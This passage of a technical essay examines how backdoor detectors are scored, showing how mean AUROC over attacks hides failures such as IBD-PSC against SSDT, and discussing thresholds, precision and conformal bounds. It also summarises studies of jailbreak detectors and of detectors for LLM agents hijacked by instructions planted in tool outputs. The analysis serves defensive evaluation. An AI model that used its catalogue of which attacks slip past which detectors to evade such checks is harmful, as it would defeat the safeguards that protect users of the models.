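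But more test images don't remove the variation between networks. Qi and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and STRIP's TPR against ISSBA on CIFAR-10 averaged 67.4% with a standard deviation of 45.8 percentage points. Three values between 0 and 100% can produce those figures only if two are above 80% and the third is about 15% or lower. STRIP counts as unsuccessful because its average is below 80%, but someone who trained only one network would probably have reported a success.

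## What does an average over attacks conceal?

A detector can have a good average AUROC and still be useless against one of the attacks it covers. In the TED++ paper's CIFAR-10 table, IBD-PSC has a mean AUROC of 0.888, the second highest of the five detectors, but its AUROC against the source-specific attack SSDT is 0.485, which is no better than guessing. On GTSRB, its mean is 0.837, but it scores only 0.488 against TaCT and 0.531 against SSDT.

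### Means and minimums in the TED++ tables

The table below uses the AUROCs Le and colleagues report for nine attacks. The worst case is the lowest of the nine, and a failure is an AUROC below their pass mark of 0.7.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: mean | worst case | failures | GTSRB: mean | worst case | failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED++ | 0.967 | 0.917 (WaNet) | 0 | 0.958 | 0.914 (WaNet) | 0 |
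| IBD-PSC | 0.888 | 0.485 (SSDT) | 1 | 0.837 | 0.488 (TaCT) | 2 |
| TED | 0.830 | 0.623 (Ada-Blend) | 3 | 0.907 | 0.740 (Ada-Blend) | 0 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.768 | 0.497 (SSDT) | 3 | 0.604 | 0.215 (Trojan) | 6 |
| STRIP | 0.691 | 0.456 (WaNet) | 4 | 0.771 | 0.425 (TaCT) | 3 |

The mean gives each of the nine attacks equal weight, so a single failure can't lower it much. A detector with an AUROC of 1.0 against eight attacks and 0.5 against the ninth would have a mean of 0.944. That is higher than every mean in the table except the two for TED++.

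On GTSRB, the detectors rank in the same order by mean and by worst case. On CIFAR-10 the orders differ because IBD-PSC is second by mean and fourth by worst case. Its place below SCALE-UP means little, since their worst-case scores, 0.485 and 0.497, are both about chance. TED also has a better worst case than IBD-PSC. It fails against three attacks but still ranks the images better than chance each time, while IBD-PSC fails completely against one. IBD-PSC's mean is 0.059 higher than TED's, but TED is clearly the better choice for somebody worried about SSDT, against which its AUROC is 0.925.

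A mediocre average can also hide strong results against particular attacks. STRIP averages 0.771 on GTSRB, but its AUROC is above 0.9 against five of the nine attacks, and it beats TED++ against two of them, BadNets and IAD.

### One attack decides the TinyImageNet ranking

With only four attacks on TinyImageNet, each one makes up a quarter of the mean.

| | IBD-PSC | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 0.882 |
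| Ada-Patch | 0.999 | 0.960 |
| Trojan | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| SSDT | 0.335 | 0.792 |
| Mean of all four | 0.821 | 0.892 |
| Mean without SSDT | 0.983 | 0.925 |

IBD-PSC has the higher AUROC against three of the four attacks but the lower mean, and removing SSDT from the average reverses the ranking. IBD-PSC could have ranked first without passing against SSDT, since an AUROC of 0.618 there would have made the two means equal and is still a failure by the paper's own standard.

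One can also ask how much weight SSDT needs before TED++ comes out ahead. If SSDT has weight *w* and the other three attacks share the rest equally, the two weighted means are

IBD-PSC: 0.983 × (1 − *w*) + 0.335 × *w*

TED++: 0.925 × (1 − *w*) + 0.792 × *w*.

The averages for TED++ and IBD-PSC are equal when *w*, the weight on SSDT, is about 0.11. TED++ is better on average if a user expects more than about one attack in nine to resemble SSDT, and IBD-PSC is better if the user expects fewer. Averaging equally over four attacks sets *w* at 0.25, probably without anyone intending it as an estimate of what attackers do.

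The reversal also depends on how many clean images the defender has. In a separate experiment on TinyImageNet, Le and colleagues ran TED++ with two reference images per class instead of five. Its mean AUROC over the same four attacks was 0.810, slightly below IBD-PSC's 0.821, though the gap is too small to mean much. Their lowest scores on a single attack still differed much more, at 0.722 for TED++ and 0.335 for IBD-PSC.

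### The choice of attacks

In the paper that introduced it, IBD-PSC has a mean AUROC of 0.991 over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 (printed as 0.992 in the table). In the TED++ paper, its mean over nine attacks is 0.888. The two averages cover different sets of attacks, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the detector was run badly in either paper.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. Both tables include BadNets, Blend, IAD and WaNet, and IBD-PSC averages 0.991 over these four in both papers. It averages only 0.806 over the other five attacks in the TED++ table, which are Ada-Patch, Ada-Blend, Trojan, TaCT and SSDT. The papers also disagree about Ada-Patch and TaCT, for which Hou and colleagues report much higher AUROCs in their appendix. Using their two values in the TED++ table would raise its nine-attack mean from 0.888 to 0.918, which closes a little over a quarter of the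 gap.

Both selections of attacks are reasonable. Hou and colleagues included a rotation trigger and a physical trigger, and the later paper leaves out both. But a detector's mean score depends on which attacks are included, and changing the attacks can affect it as much as changing the detector.

An average hides a detector's failure more when many of the attacks are similar. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 against every patch attack and 0.5 against every source-specific attack. With one attack of each kind, its mean is 0.74. With five patch attacks and one source-specific attack, the mean is 0.90, and with nine patch attacks it is 0.93. The extra patch attacks add almost no information about the detector, but they raise the mean and make its failure on source-specific attacks harder to see.

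Le and colleagues describe the four attacks in the TinyImageNet table, for example, as representatives of different categories, and the attacks do differ in how much control the attacker has over training. But BadNets and Ada-Patch both use a patch as the trigger, and Trojan usually does too. SSDT is the only source-specific attack of the four.

The number of source-specific attacks in a paper also affects the averages of other kinds of detector. In their class subspace orthogonalization experiments, Yang and colleagues found that, at similar poisoning rates, detectors of backdoored models consistently did worse when the attack started from one or a few classes than when it worked on all of them. The settings of each attack also affect the results. They cite UNICORN, a detector that correctly identified 95% of BadNets models when 5% of the training images were poisoned but only 54% when 0.1%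 were. "BadNets" in a table refers to one of many versions of the attack, and the average over the same named attacks is higher when a paper uses versions that are easier to detect.

### A 71% average with three zeros

The same thing happens with averages of other measures. The SCR paper (2026), by a different team, also Yang and colleagues, compares filters for poisoned training sets by their TPR. One older filter, AGPD, uses the gradients of a network's activations to find suspicious classes and then suspicious images within them. On CIFAR-10 its average TPR over twelve attacks is 71.19%. That average doesn't show whether AGPD catches about seven in ten poisoned images in a typical attack.

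AGPD caught none of the poisoned images in three of the attacks, BAAT, COMBAT and Label-Consistent. Its TPR was above 95% against eight of the other nine, and only BadNets, at 70.8%, was near the average. The three attacks it missed are all clean-label attacks, which poison only images that already belong to the target class. AGPD caught every poisoned image in SIG, the fourth clean-label attack in the table.

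Against COMBAT, AGPD flagged 18.17% of the clean images (about 8,600) but none of the poisoned ones. It probably singled out the wrong classes.

Confusion training, which learns from deliberately mislabelled images, has a higher average of 80.27% on CIFAR-10, but it caught none of the images poisoned by Ada-Blend or by BPP, whose trigger slightly reduces an image's colour depth. On TinyImageNet it has the highest average of the older filters, 87.00%, but caught none of the images poisoned by BAAT. Yang and colleagues print every TPR below 80% in grey and mention the BAAT failure in their text, so a careful reader would notice it, but another paper that copied only the averages would leave it out.

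An average also depends on how it counts attacks that give no usable number. SCAn, another of the older filters, failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and the table has dashes in those cells. Its average of 39.99% counts each dash as zero. Over the other five attacks, the average would be 95.97%. Zero is the right value here because a filter that can't find the poisoned class removes nothing, but a table that left the dashes out of the average would also look normal.

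Yang and colleagues also excluded attacks that worked less than 80% of the time. That removed COMBAT, Label-Consistent and SIG from the TinyImageNet average but not from the CIFAR-10 average. AGPD's average TPR on CIFAR-10 rises from 71.2% to 83.8% when only the nine attacks included in both averages are counted.

### Do the printed averages match their rows?

It is worth taking a minute to check a printed average. The wrong average for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, 0.731 instead of 0.874, also appears in the version that Hou and colleagues published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and it isn't the only wrong average. The table compares the printed averages in their three main tables with the means of the seven AUROCs in each row.

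| Detector | CIFAR-10: printed | recomputed | GTSRB: printed | recomputed | SubImageNet-200: printed | recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.663 | 0.645 | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| TeCo | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.908 | 0.904 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.731 | 0.874 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 0.725 | 0.747 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Only one of the twelve averages, the one for IBD-PSC on SubImageNet-200, matches the results in its row. The others are off by more than rounding error, though most of the discrepancies are too small to matter. Perhaps some of the averages come from an earlier draft with slightly different results.

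One mistyped cell alone can't explain the error for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, because even the highest value in the row would have to be below zero to bring the mean down to 0.731. The seven values add up to 6.115. A total of 5.115 would give a mean of 0.731, so someone may have dropped a 1 when adding them.

In the printed averages, this error inflates IBD-PSC's lead over SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 from 0.117 to 0.261. It also makes TeCo appear far better than SCALE-UP, when SCALE-UP is slightly ahead over the original seven attacks. Hou and colleagues tested six more attacks in their appendix. Over all thirteen, TeCo does lead SCALE-UP, with an average of 0.899 against 0.825, and IBD-PSC is still first.

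The averages in the TED++ paper are more accurate. All ten mean AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB are correct, and on TinyImageNet only TED's is slightly off, at 0.6934 instead of 0.6941. The summary sentences are less reliable. Le and colleagues give the improvement over IBD-PSC on CIFAR-10 as 8.12%, but their means imply 8.82%. Their abstract also reports gains of up to 14% over the next-best method, probably based on the 14.36% lead over IBD-PSC on GTSRB. However, IBD-PSC came third on that dataset, and the lead over second-placed TED was 5.63%.

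### The case for the minimum

An attacker who knows that a company runs IBD-PSC, and who can train the network, would choose SSDT rather than pick an attack at random. The detector's results against the other eight attacks would then be irrelevant, so the worst-case AUROC is the right summary of its performance against this attacker.

Researchers have dealt with the same question for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that has no backdoor. *Position* (2024) defines an average error over attacks and a worst-case error, and suggests that the worst case may be more realistic in security-critical uses because an attacker would keep exploiting any weakness. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) reports an average-case and a worst-case score for each of 16 defences. It also reports results for each attack, which show that attacks that shift pixels around were generally the hardest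 to defend against.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends taking the worst case separately for each image, counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. This makes sense for adversarial examples, because an attacker can try many alterations of one image on the same model. It doesn't carry over well to backdoors. A WaNet warp doesn't activate a backdoor trained with a BadNets patch, so the attacker has to choose a trigger before training (or plant several backdoors in one network, which none of these tables test). The lowest AUROC over the attacks reflects that choice more closely.

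Reporting the minimum AUROC also makes it harder to hide a failure. Adding easy attacks to a table, such as ten more kinds of patch, can raise the mean, but no added attack can raise the minimum.

### The case against it

The minimum covers only the attacks in the table, so a paper can still raise it by leaving one out. Such omissions affect the minimum more than the mean. IBD-PSC's worst case on CIFAR-10 is 0.972 in the main table of Hou and colleagues, 0.939 when the appendix is included, and 0.485 in the TED++ paper. Its mean varies much less, between 0.888 and 0.991.

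The minimum is also noisier than the mean. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.95 against each of nine attacks, and each test uses 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, as the TED and TED++ results probably did. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of 0.023. The mean of the nine has a standard error of 0.008 and is right on average. The lowest of nine normally distributed values is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true value, so the expected worst case is about 0.916. With three attacks it would be about 0.93. A detector that is equally good against every attack therefore appears to have a weak spot, which looks worse the more attacks the paper includes. TED++ has worst cases of 0.917 and 0.914, so its apparent weakness against WaNet may be partly bad luck. But WaNet was its worst attack on both datasets, which luck alone would not often produce.

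Large test sets mostly solve this. With 10,000 images of each kind, the expected worst case in the example would be about 0.947. Other choices, such as the clean reference set, still affect the worst case. When Le and colleagues reduced TED's reference set on GTSRB from 20 images per class to five, the detector's worst-case AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.740, more than three times the drop in its mean.

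Taking the minimum over attacks assumes that the attacker knows which detector is in use. For an attacker who doesn't know, SSDT would be the natural choice, because it has the lowest AUROC averaged over the five detectors in the CIFAR-10 table, 0.679. But if the defender were running TED++, the AUROC against SSDT would be 0.998, and WaNet would have been the better choice.

The average also ignores what each attack requires. SSDT needs control over the training process, while TaCT needs only some poisoned data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that comparisons are meaningful only under a single threat model, meaning one set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. In the TED++ paper, Le and colleagues state that their attacker only poisons training data, but four of their nine attacks, including SSDT, involve control over training.

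Under the stated threat model, which excludes SSDT, IBD-PSC's worst-case AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be 0.834 instead of 0.485. On TinyImageNet, only BadNets and Ada-Patch would remain, and IBD-PSC would beat TED++ against both. Its worst case on GTSRB would not improve, because that attack is TaCT, which would stay in the list. The narrower threat model suits a company that trains its own network on data from the internet. A user who downloads a finished model doesn't know how it was trained and should keep SSDT in the list.

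The harm from a missed attack is harder to judge. A source-specific backdoor can still be dangerous even though it works on fewer images, because an attacker who wants a car to ignore stop signs needs the trigger to work only on stop signs. None of these papers estimates how likely or how harmful each attack is. The mean gives every attack equal weight, and the minimum gives all the weight to the attack with the lowest score. Both are assumptions about attackers, and the right weighting for most users is probably somewhere in between.

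### Spread and family averages

When Liu and colleagues evaluate TeCo, they report both the mean AUROC across attacks and its standard deviation, which they call stability, for each dataset and network. The rival with the best results, FreqDetector, looks for traces that triggers leave in the frequencies of an image. On CIFAR-10 with one standard network, TeCo has a mean of 0.918 and a standard deviation of 0.026, while FreqDetector has a mean of 0.888 and a standard deviation of 0.138.

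The second number is a useful warning here because the means are close. FreqDetector has an AUROC of at least 0.886 against six of the seven attacks but only 0.566 against WaNet. It beats TeCo against four of the seven attacks, but as on TinyImageNet, one attack decides the ranking. Without WaNet, FreqDetector's mean would be 0.942 against TeCo's 0.919.

A standard deviation doesn't show whether a detector had one very bad result or uneven results throughout, though. In the CIFAR-10 table of the TED++ paper, IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP have almost the same standard deviation, 0.154 and 0.153, but IBD-PSC has one very bad result while SCALE-UP's results are scattered from 0.50 to 0.97. A detector that scored 0.5, no better than chance, against every attack would have a standard deviation of zero. Like the mean, the standard deviation also depends on the attacks and the setup. The seven AUROCs that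 Hou and colleagues report for TeCo on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 0.105, four times the figure from Liu and colleagues.

Another remedy is to average within each attack family first and then across families, so that five patch attacks together count no more than one would. But someone has to define the families. The table shows the TED++ paper's CIFAR-10 results under two groupings. The first has five families: patch (BadNets, Ada-Patch and Trojan), blended (Blend and Ada-Blend), warped (WaNet), sample-specific (IAD) and source-specific (TaCT and SSDT). The second only separates source-specific attacks from the rest.

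| Detector | Nine attacks, equal weight | Five families, equal weight | Two groups, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED++ | 0.967 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.807 |
| TED | 0.830 | 0.843 | 0.821 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.690 |
| STRIP | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.614 |

With five families, IBD-PSC scores slightly higher than in the plain average, because source-specific attacks make up a fifth of the total instead of two ninths. With two groups, source-specific attacks make up half, and IBD-PSC drops below TED. Both groupings are defensible, since the first groups attacks by trigger and the second by the rule that decides which images the trigger works on.

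Attack families can also overlap. Liu and colleagues sort their seven attacks into universal, sample-specific and invisible triggers, but LIRA and SSBA are both sample-specific and invisible. Averaging within a group can hide a failure, too. FreqDetector's mean over the three invisible attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.791, above the usual pass mark of 0.7, although it scores only 0.566 against WaNet, one of the three.

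## Can a detector with a high AUROC still be unusable?

A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, while a defender has to pick one before seeing any attack. The detector can score poisoned images above most clean ones and still catch almost no poisoned images, because the threshold is too high or because a few clean images score even higher. Le and colleagues report an F1 next to each AUROC, and the two sometimes differ widely.

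### High AUROC, low F1

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the AUROC and F1, assuming equal numbers of poisoned and clean test images.

| Detector and dataset | Attack | AUROC | F1 | Attacks caught (TPR) | Clean images flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC, GTSRB | Blend | 0.912 | 0.361 | 22–25% | at most 12% |
| IBD-PSC, GTSRB | Ada-Blend | 0.864 | 0.094 | 5–6% | at most 14% |
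| TED, TinyImageNet | SSDT | 0.756 | 0.000 | none | at most 24% |
| IBD-PSC, CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 0.834 | 0.876 | at least 78% | at most 28% |

With equal numbers of images, the definition of F1 can be rearranged to

TPR = F1 × (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1).

For Blend, this gives a TPR of 22% if IBD-PSC flagged no clean images, and slightly more if it flagged some. The AUROC limits how many clean images it can have flagged. To the left of the operating point, the ROC curve is no higher than the TPR at that point, so an area of at least FPR × (1 − TPR) lies above the curve. The total area above the curve is 1 − 0.912 = 0.088, so the FPR is at most 12%.

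IBD-PSC therefore missed at least three quarters of the Blend attacks but caught at least 78% of the TaCT attacks, even though its AUROC was higher on Blend (0.912) than on TaCT (0.834).

### Could a better threshold have helped?

IBD-PSC is almost certainly an example. It got an F1 of 0.36 on Blend and 0.09 on Ada-Blend, but its AUROCs imply that the best threshold would have given at least 0.79 and 0.75. To derive these bounds, suppose no threshold gives an F1 above *f*. The whole ROC curve then lies on or below the line TPR = *k*(1 + FPR), where *k* = *f* / (2 − *f*). Since the TPR also can't exceed 1, the area under the curve is at most 2 − *k*/2 − 1/(2*k*). Setting this equal to the AUROC and solving for *f* gives the lowest F1 that the best threshold could have.

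The better threshold may still not be a good one. AUROC compares every poisoned image with every clean one, so 1 − AUROC is the average share of clean images that score higher than a poisoned image. IBD-PSC would have to flag an average of about 9% of clean images to catch a Blend image, and about 14% to catch an Ada-Blend image. A few poisoned images with very low scores could account for much of that average, in which case most poisoned images could be caught while flagging fewer clean images. Le and colleagues don't report the FPR, so we can't tell whether that is the case.

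TED's failure against SSDT is harder to repair. Its F1 of zero means it flagged no poisoned images. With an AUROC of 0.756, the best threshold is guaranteed an F1 of only 0.670, compared with 0.667 for flagging every image. On average, 24% of clean images scored higher than an SSDT image.

TED++ shows what a better threshold might achieve with a similar ranking. Against the same attack, its AUROC is 0.792 and its F1 is 0.7921. If the test had 50 poisoned and 50 clean images, as seems likely, that F1 is possible only if TED++ caught 40 poisoned images and flagged 11 clean ones. This is much better than catching nothing, but few people would use a firewall that rejects about a fifth of clean images.

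### The left edge of the curve

The two detectors used to illustrate Hand's objection had the same AUROC, but only one suited a firewall that needs a low FPR. Two detectors that share a higher AUROC can differ in the same way.

Suppose one detector gives 80% of poisoned images a higher score than any clean image, but can't distinguish the other 20% from clean images. Its ROC curve rises vertically to a TPR of 80%, then runs in a straight line to the top-right corner. A second detector gives 80% of clean images a lower score than any poisoned image, but can't distinguish the other 20% from poisoned images. Its curve rises in a straight line to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 20%, then stays flat. Both have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The last column shows the bell-curve model used earlier to convert AUROCs into TPRs.

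| FPR | TPR if a fifth of attacks look clean | TPR if a fifth of clean images look poisoned | TPR under the bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 30% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% | 83% |

At an FPR of 1%, the first detector catches sixteen times as many attacks as the second. The second could do even worse and still have an AUROC of 0.90. If 10% of clean images scored above every poisoned image and the rest scored below them all, its TPR would be zero at any FPR below 10%.

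Curves like this occur in practice. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce something it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt with harmless and harmful reference prompts at each layer of the model, much as TED does with images. Against one type of attack on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks at a threshold intended to give an FPR of 5%. Against the same attack on Llama-2, MTK's TPR rose from 11% to 100% when the FPR increased from 5.4% to 7.6%.

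The choice of reference prompts mattered too. On a third model, Mistral, the TPR against this attack ranged from 0% to 100% across random draws of these prompts, even though the threshold was reset to an FPR of 5% each time, but MTK's overall AUROC changed fairly little. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the differences between draws were not always larger than the uncertainty from the sample of prompts, but a test with a single set of reference prompts would have missed them.

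### Rare attacks

Backdoor papers usually test on about as many poisoned images as clean ones, but attacks are probably rare in real use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 images carries a trigger, and a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Under the bell-curve model, its AUROC is 0.99.

Out of 100,000 images, 100 are poisoned and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean images, which is 4,995. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are correct, so its precision is 1.9%. In general, if a share π of the images is poisoned,

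precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The AUROC doesn't change with π, so it gives no warning of this. The table shows the precision for a TPR of 95%.

| FPR | 1 in 10 images poisoned | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 49% |

When attacks are rare, reducing the FPR improves precision far more than increasing the TPR. If 1 image in 1,000 is poisoned, raising the TPR from 95% to 100% would increase precision from 1.87% to 1.96%, while reducing the FPR from 5% to 1% would increase it to nearly 9%.

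*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect for language models that use tools such as email. An attacker can plant instructions in the text a tool returns, and the detectors look for signs of this in the record of the model's tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen on the training data, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of sessions without an attack. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

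Precision also depended on the harmless sessions in the test. It was 0.117 when they were all ordinary and 0.039 when they were all designed to be difficult. Abbasi and colleagues also reviewed eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to check every flagged image, they would soon stop paying attention with 52 false alarms for each attack. If the system refuses the image and asks for another, the FPR matters most to the user, and refusing 5% of clean images may be acceptable.

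### Setting the threshold from clean images

A defender can set the detection threshold from trusted clean images without knowing anything about the attack, as Gao and colleagues did for STRIP.

Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, do this for a newer version of TED. TED-LaST gives more weight to the layers that separate the classes well, and judges each image only against clean images of the predicted class. Each class has its own threshold, set for an FPR of 5%. The paper reports precision and F1 on 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images, which is enough to recover the TPR and FPR:

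TPR = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) and FPR = TPR × (1 / precision − 1).

On CIFAR-10, this gives the following:

| Detector | Ada-Blend: TPR | FPR | Ada-Patch: TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 4% | 5.0% | 1% | 5.0% |
| TeCo | 50% | 5.1% | 1% | 4.7% |
| TED | 57% | 8.1% | 70% | 6.6% |
| TED-LaST | 93% | 6.0% | 91% | 5.0% |

The FPRs are all fairly close to 5%, so the method does what it is meant to do. The detectors are also easy to compare, because the differences in TPR are far too large to come from the small differences in FPR. But the same table shows the method's limits. STRIP flagged the intended 5% of clean images but caught only 1% of the Ada-Patch attacks, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of all images at random.

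A threshold that flags 5% of the clean reference images may flag more than 5% of new ones, because the reference images are only a sample. Conformal methods allow for this. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, add a safety margin to the threshold. With *n* clean images, the share of them that scores at or below the threshold has to be

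1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) ),

where α is the highest acceptable FPR and δ is the risk of exceeding it. If new clean images come from the same source as the reference images, the FPR is then at most α with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This works for any detector whose scores are continuous and remain independent of each other. In ten repeats of each experiment on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the average FPR stayed in line with the bound for all ten attacks.

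The margin makes the threshold much stricter. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean images by default. With that many, guaranteeing an FPR of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires a margin of 0.043, so the threshold can flag only about 7 of the 1,000 images instead of 50. Under the bell-curve model, this would reduce the TPR of a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 from 57% to about 26%. Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 1% would take more than 18,000 clean images. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, or 50 in total, the method can't guarantee any FPR below 19%.

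*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes, as background to its own method, a less demanding version with a weaker guarantee. This version counts how many of the *n* reference images score at least as high as the new image, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. It flags the new image if the result is 0.05 or less. With 50 reference images, it flags an image if at most one of them scores at least as high. The FPR is then 2/51, or 3.9%, on average over all the reference sets the defender might have drawn, but about one set in twenty would give an FPR above 9%.

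### What the guarantee leaves out

These guarantees assume that the reference images are as new to the detector as the images it will judge later. TED++ doesn't meet this condition. It fits its model of normal rank sequences to the same clean images that it uses to set the threshold, so those images will tend to look more normal than new ones. The threshold was often too low, as in the TaCT example: the F1 values imply that TED++ flagged between 3 and 11 of the 50 clean images in eight of the nine CIFAR-10 tests, or 6% to 22%. (The ninth F1, for WaNet, doesn't fit any count.)

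Having only 50 reference images probably made this worse. TED-LaST also fits its model and sets its thresholds on the same images, but it uses 200 per class, and its FPR on CIFAR-10 was at most 6%. A defender could fit the model on some of the clean images and set the threshold on the rest, though with only 50 images both sets would be small.

The guarantee also fails if the incoming images change. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on curated harmless prompts, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK's FPR rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. For a traffic sign classifier, a new camera or snow could similarly raise the FPR.

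Finally, a bound on the FPR doesn't bound the TPR, and Xian and colleagues point out that nothing can be proved about the TPR without assumptions about the attack. They derive the best possible detection rule for a simplified case, with normally distributed data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds the same pattern to every image. On real networks, the detector they based on this rule had AUROCs above 0.9 in most tests but only 0.71 against TaCT on GTSRB. Under the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.71 would mean catching about 19% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, even if the bound on the FPR held.

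Chen and colleagues' method, which filters training sets of captioned images, instead bounds the share of poisoned image-caption pairs that it misses. It needs a reference set of poisoned pairs to do this, so it first collects the pairs whose captions fit their images worst. The bound holds only if the remaining poisoned pairs resemble the collected ones, which is doubtful because the method picks the most obvious cases. A firewall has no such reference set before the first attack.

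### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Some papers avoid the problem by choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the labelled test images, as Keenan and colleagues did for DER. A user can't do this and may get much worse results.

TeCo's accuracy depends on how its threshold is chosen. When Liu and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each attack, TeCo classified about 92% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10 with a standard network, averaged over seven attacks. When they set the threshold to the average score of 50 clean images, accuracy fell to 81%. Part of this drop comes from using the average, because many clean images may score above it.

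TeCo's best threshold for BadNets was tested on six other attacks, treated as unknown. It caught 95% of the poisoned images on average but also flagged 15% of the clean ones. This false positive rate varied from 10% to 21% between attacks, even though the threshold and the clean images stayed the same, because each attack had its own network. Defenders therefore need to calibrate the threshold on the network they use.

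A threshold tuned for F1 can also be absurd. STRIP's best threshold against WaNet on CIFAR-10 flags every image, clean or poisoned.

Small test sets make this kind of tuning more misleading. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well methods tell backdoored models from clean ones, using 18 of each per test, and sets every method's threshold to maximise its accuracy on those same 36 models. In one test, an older method had an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance, but an accuracy of 58%. With so few models, some threshold will usually look better than guessing. Wang and colleagues also checked their own method with a threshold chosen from clean models only, which is closer to what a user could do.

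### What other fields measure instead

Researchers on out-of-distribution detection have had the same argument about thresholds. In 2023, one group proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which rewards a wide gap between the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on industrial arc welding, describes AUTC alongside AUROC and the FPR at a TPR of 95%.

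To compute the AUTC, the tester rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, plots the FPR and the share of missed attacks against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. The area under the first curve is simply the mean score of the clean images, and the area under the second is 1 minus the mean score of the poisoned images. So

AUTC = ½ × (1 − mean poisoned score + mean clean score),

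and lower is better. In the worked example for SCALE-UP, with ten images and an AUROC of 0.84, the mean scores were 0.84 and 0.36, which gives an AUTC of 0.26.

A low AUTC means that a roughly placed threshold will probably still work, which is useful if the defender has no clean images for calibration. But AUTC isn't a good replacement for AUROC when comparing backdoor detectors. Squaring the scores changes the AUTC without changing which images a detector can separate, and a single extreme score can squeeze the others together when the tester rescales them. AUTC also gives no extra weight to low FPRs. If all the poisoned images scored just above all the clean ones, the AUTC would be close to 0.5, although a threshold calibrated on enough clean images could work almost perfectly.

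Researchers studying membership inference attacks, which try to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data, chose a more direct solution. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) showed that published attacks often had high, unreported FPRs, which made them impractical because most examples are not in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) then argued for reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard. The paper's own attack was ten times as powerful as earlier ones at low FPRs, and it also did better on the older measures.

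The two problems differ somewhat, because someone trying to expose private training data may be satisfied with confidently identifying a few examples, while a firewall that catches only a few attacks isn't much use. Still, the TPR at a low FPR shows directly whether a firewall would work, and backdoor papers could easily report it. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB both have at least 10,000 clean test images, so an FPR of 1% corresponds to 100 or more false alarms, enough for a decent estimate. At 0.1% there would be only about ten, so the estimate would be rougher. Detectors with coarse scores, such as SCALE-UP, may not be able to reach such a low FPR.

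## Do the three datasets test the same thing?

A detector's AUROC on one dataset poorly predicts its AUROC on another, even when the attack and the type of network stay the same. In tests by Le and colleagues, SCALE-UP has an AUROC of 0.922 against Trojan on CIFAR-10 and 0.215 on GTSRB. IBD-PSC's AUROC against TaCT drops from 0.834 to 0.488, which is no better than guessing.

### The largest changes

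Le and colleagues ran five detectors against nine attacks on both datasets, so there are 45 pairs of AUROCs to compare. These five changed the most:

| Detector | Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | Trojan | 0.922 | 0.215 |
| SCALE-UP | WaNet | 0.725 | 0.301 |
| IBD-PSC | TaCT | 0.834 | 0.488 |
| STRIP | BadNets | 0.641 | 0.953 |
| TED | Trojan | 0.629 | 0.891 |

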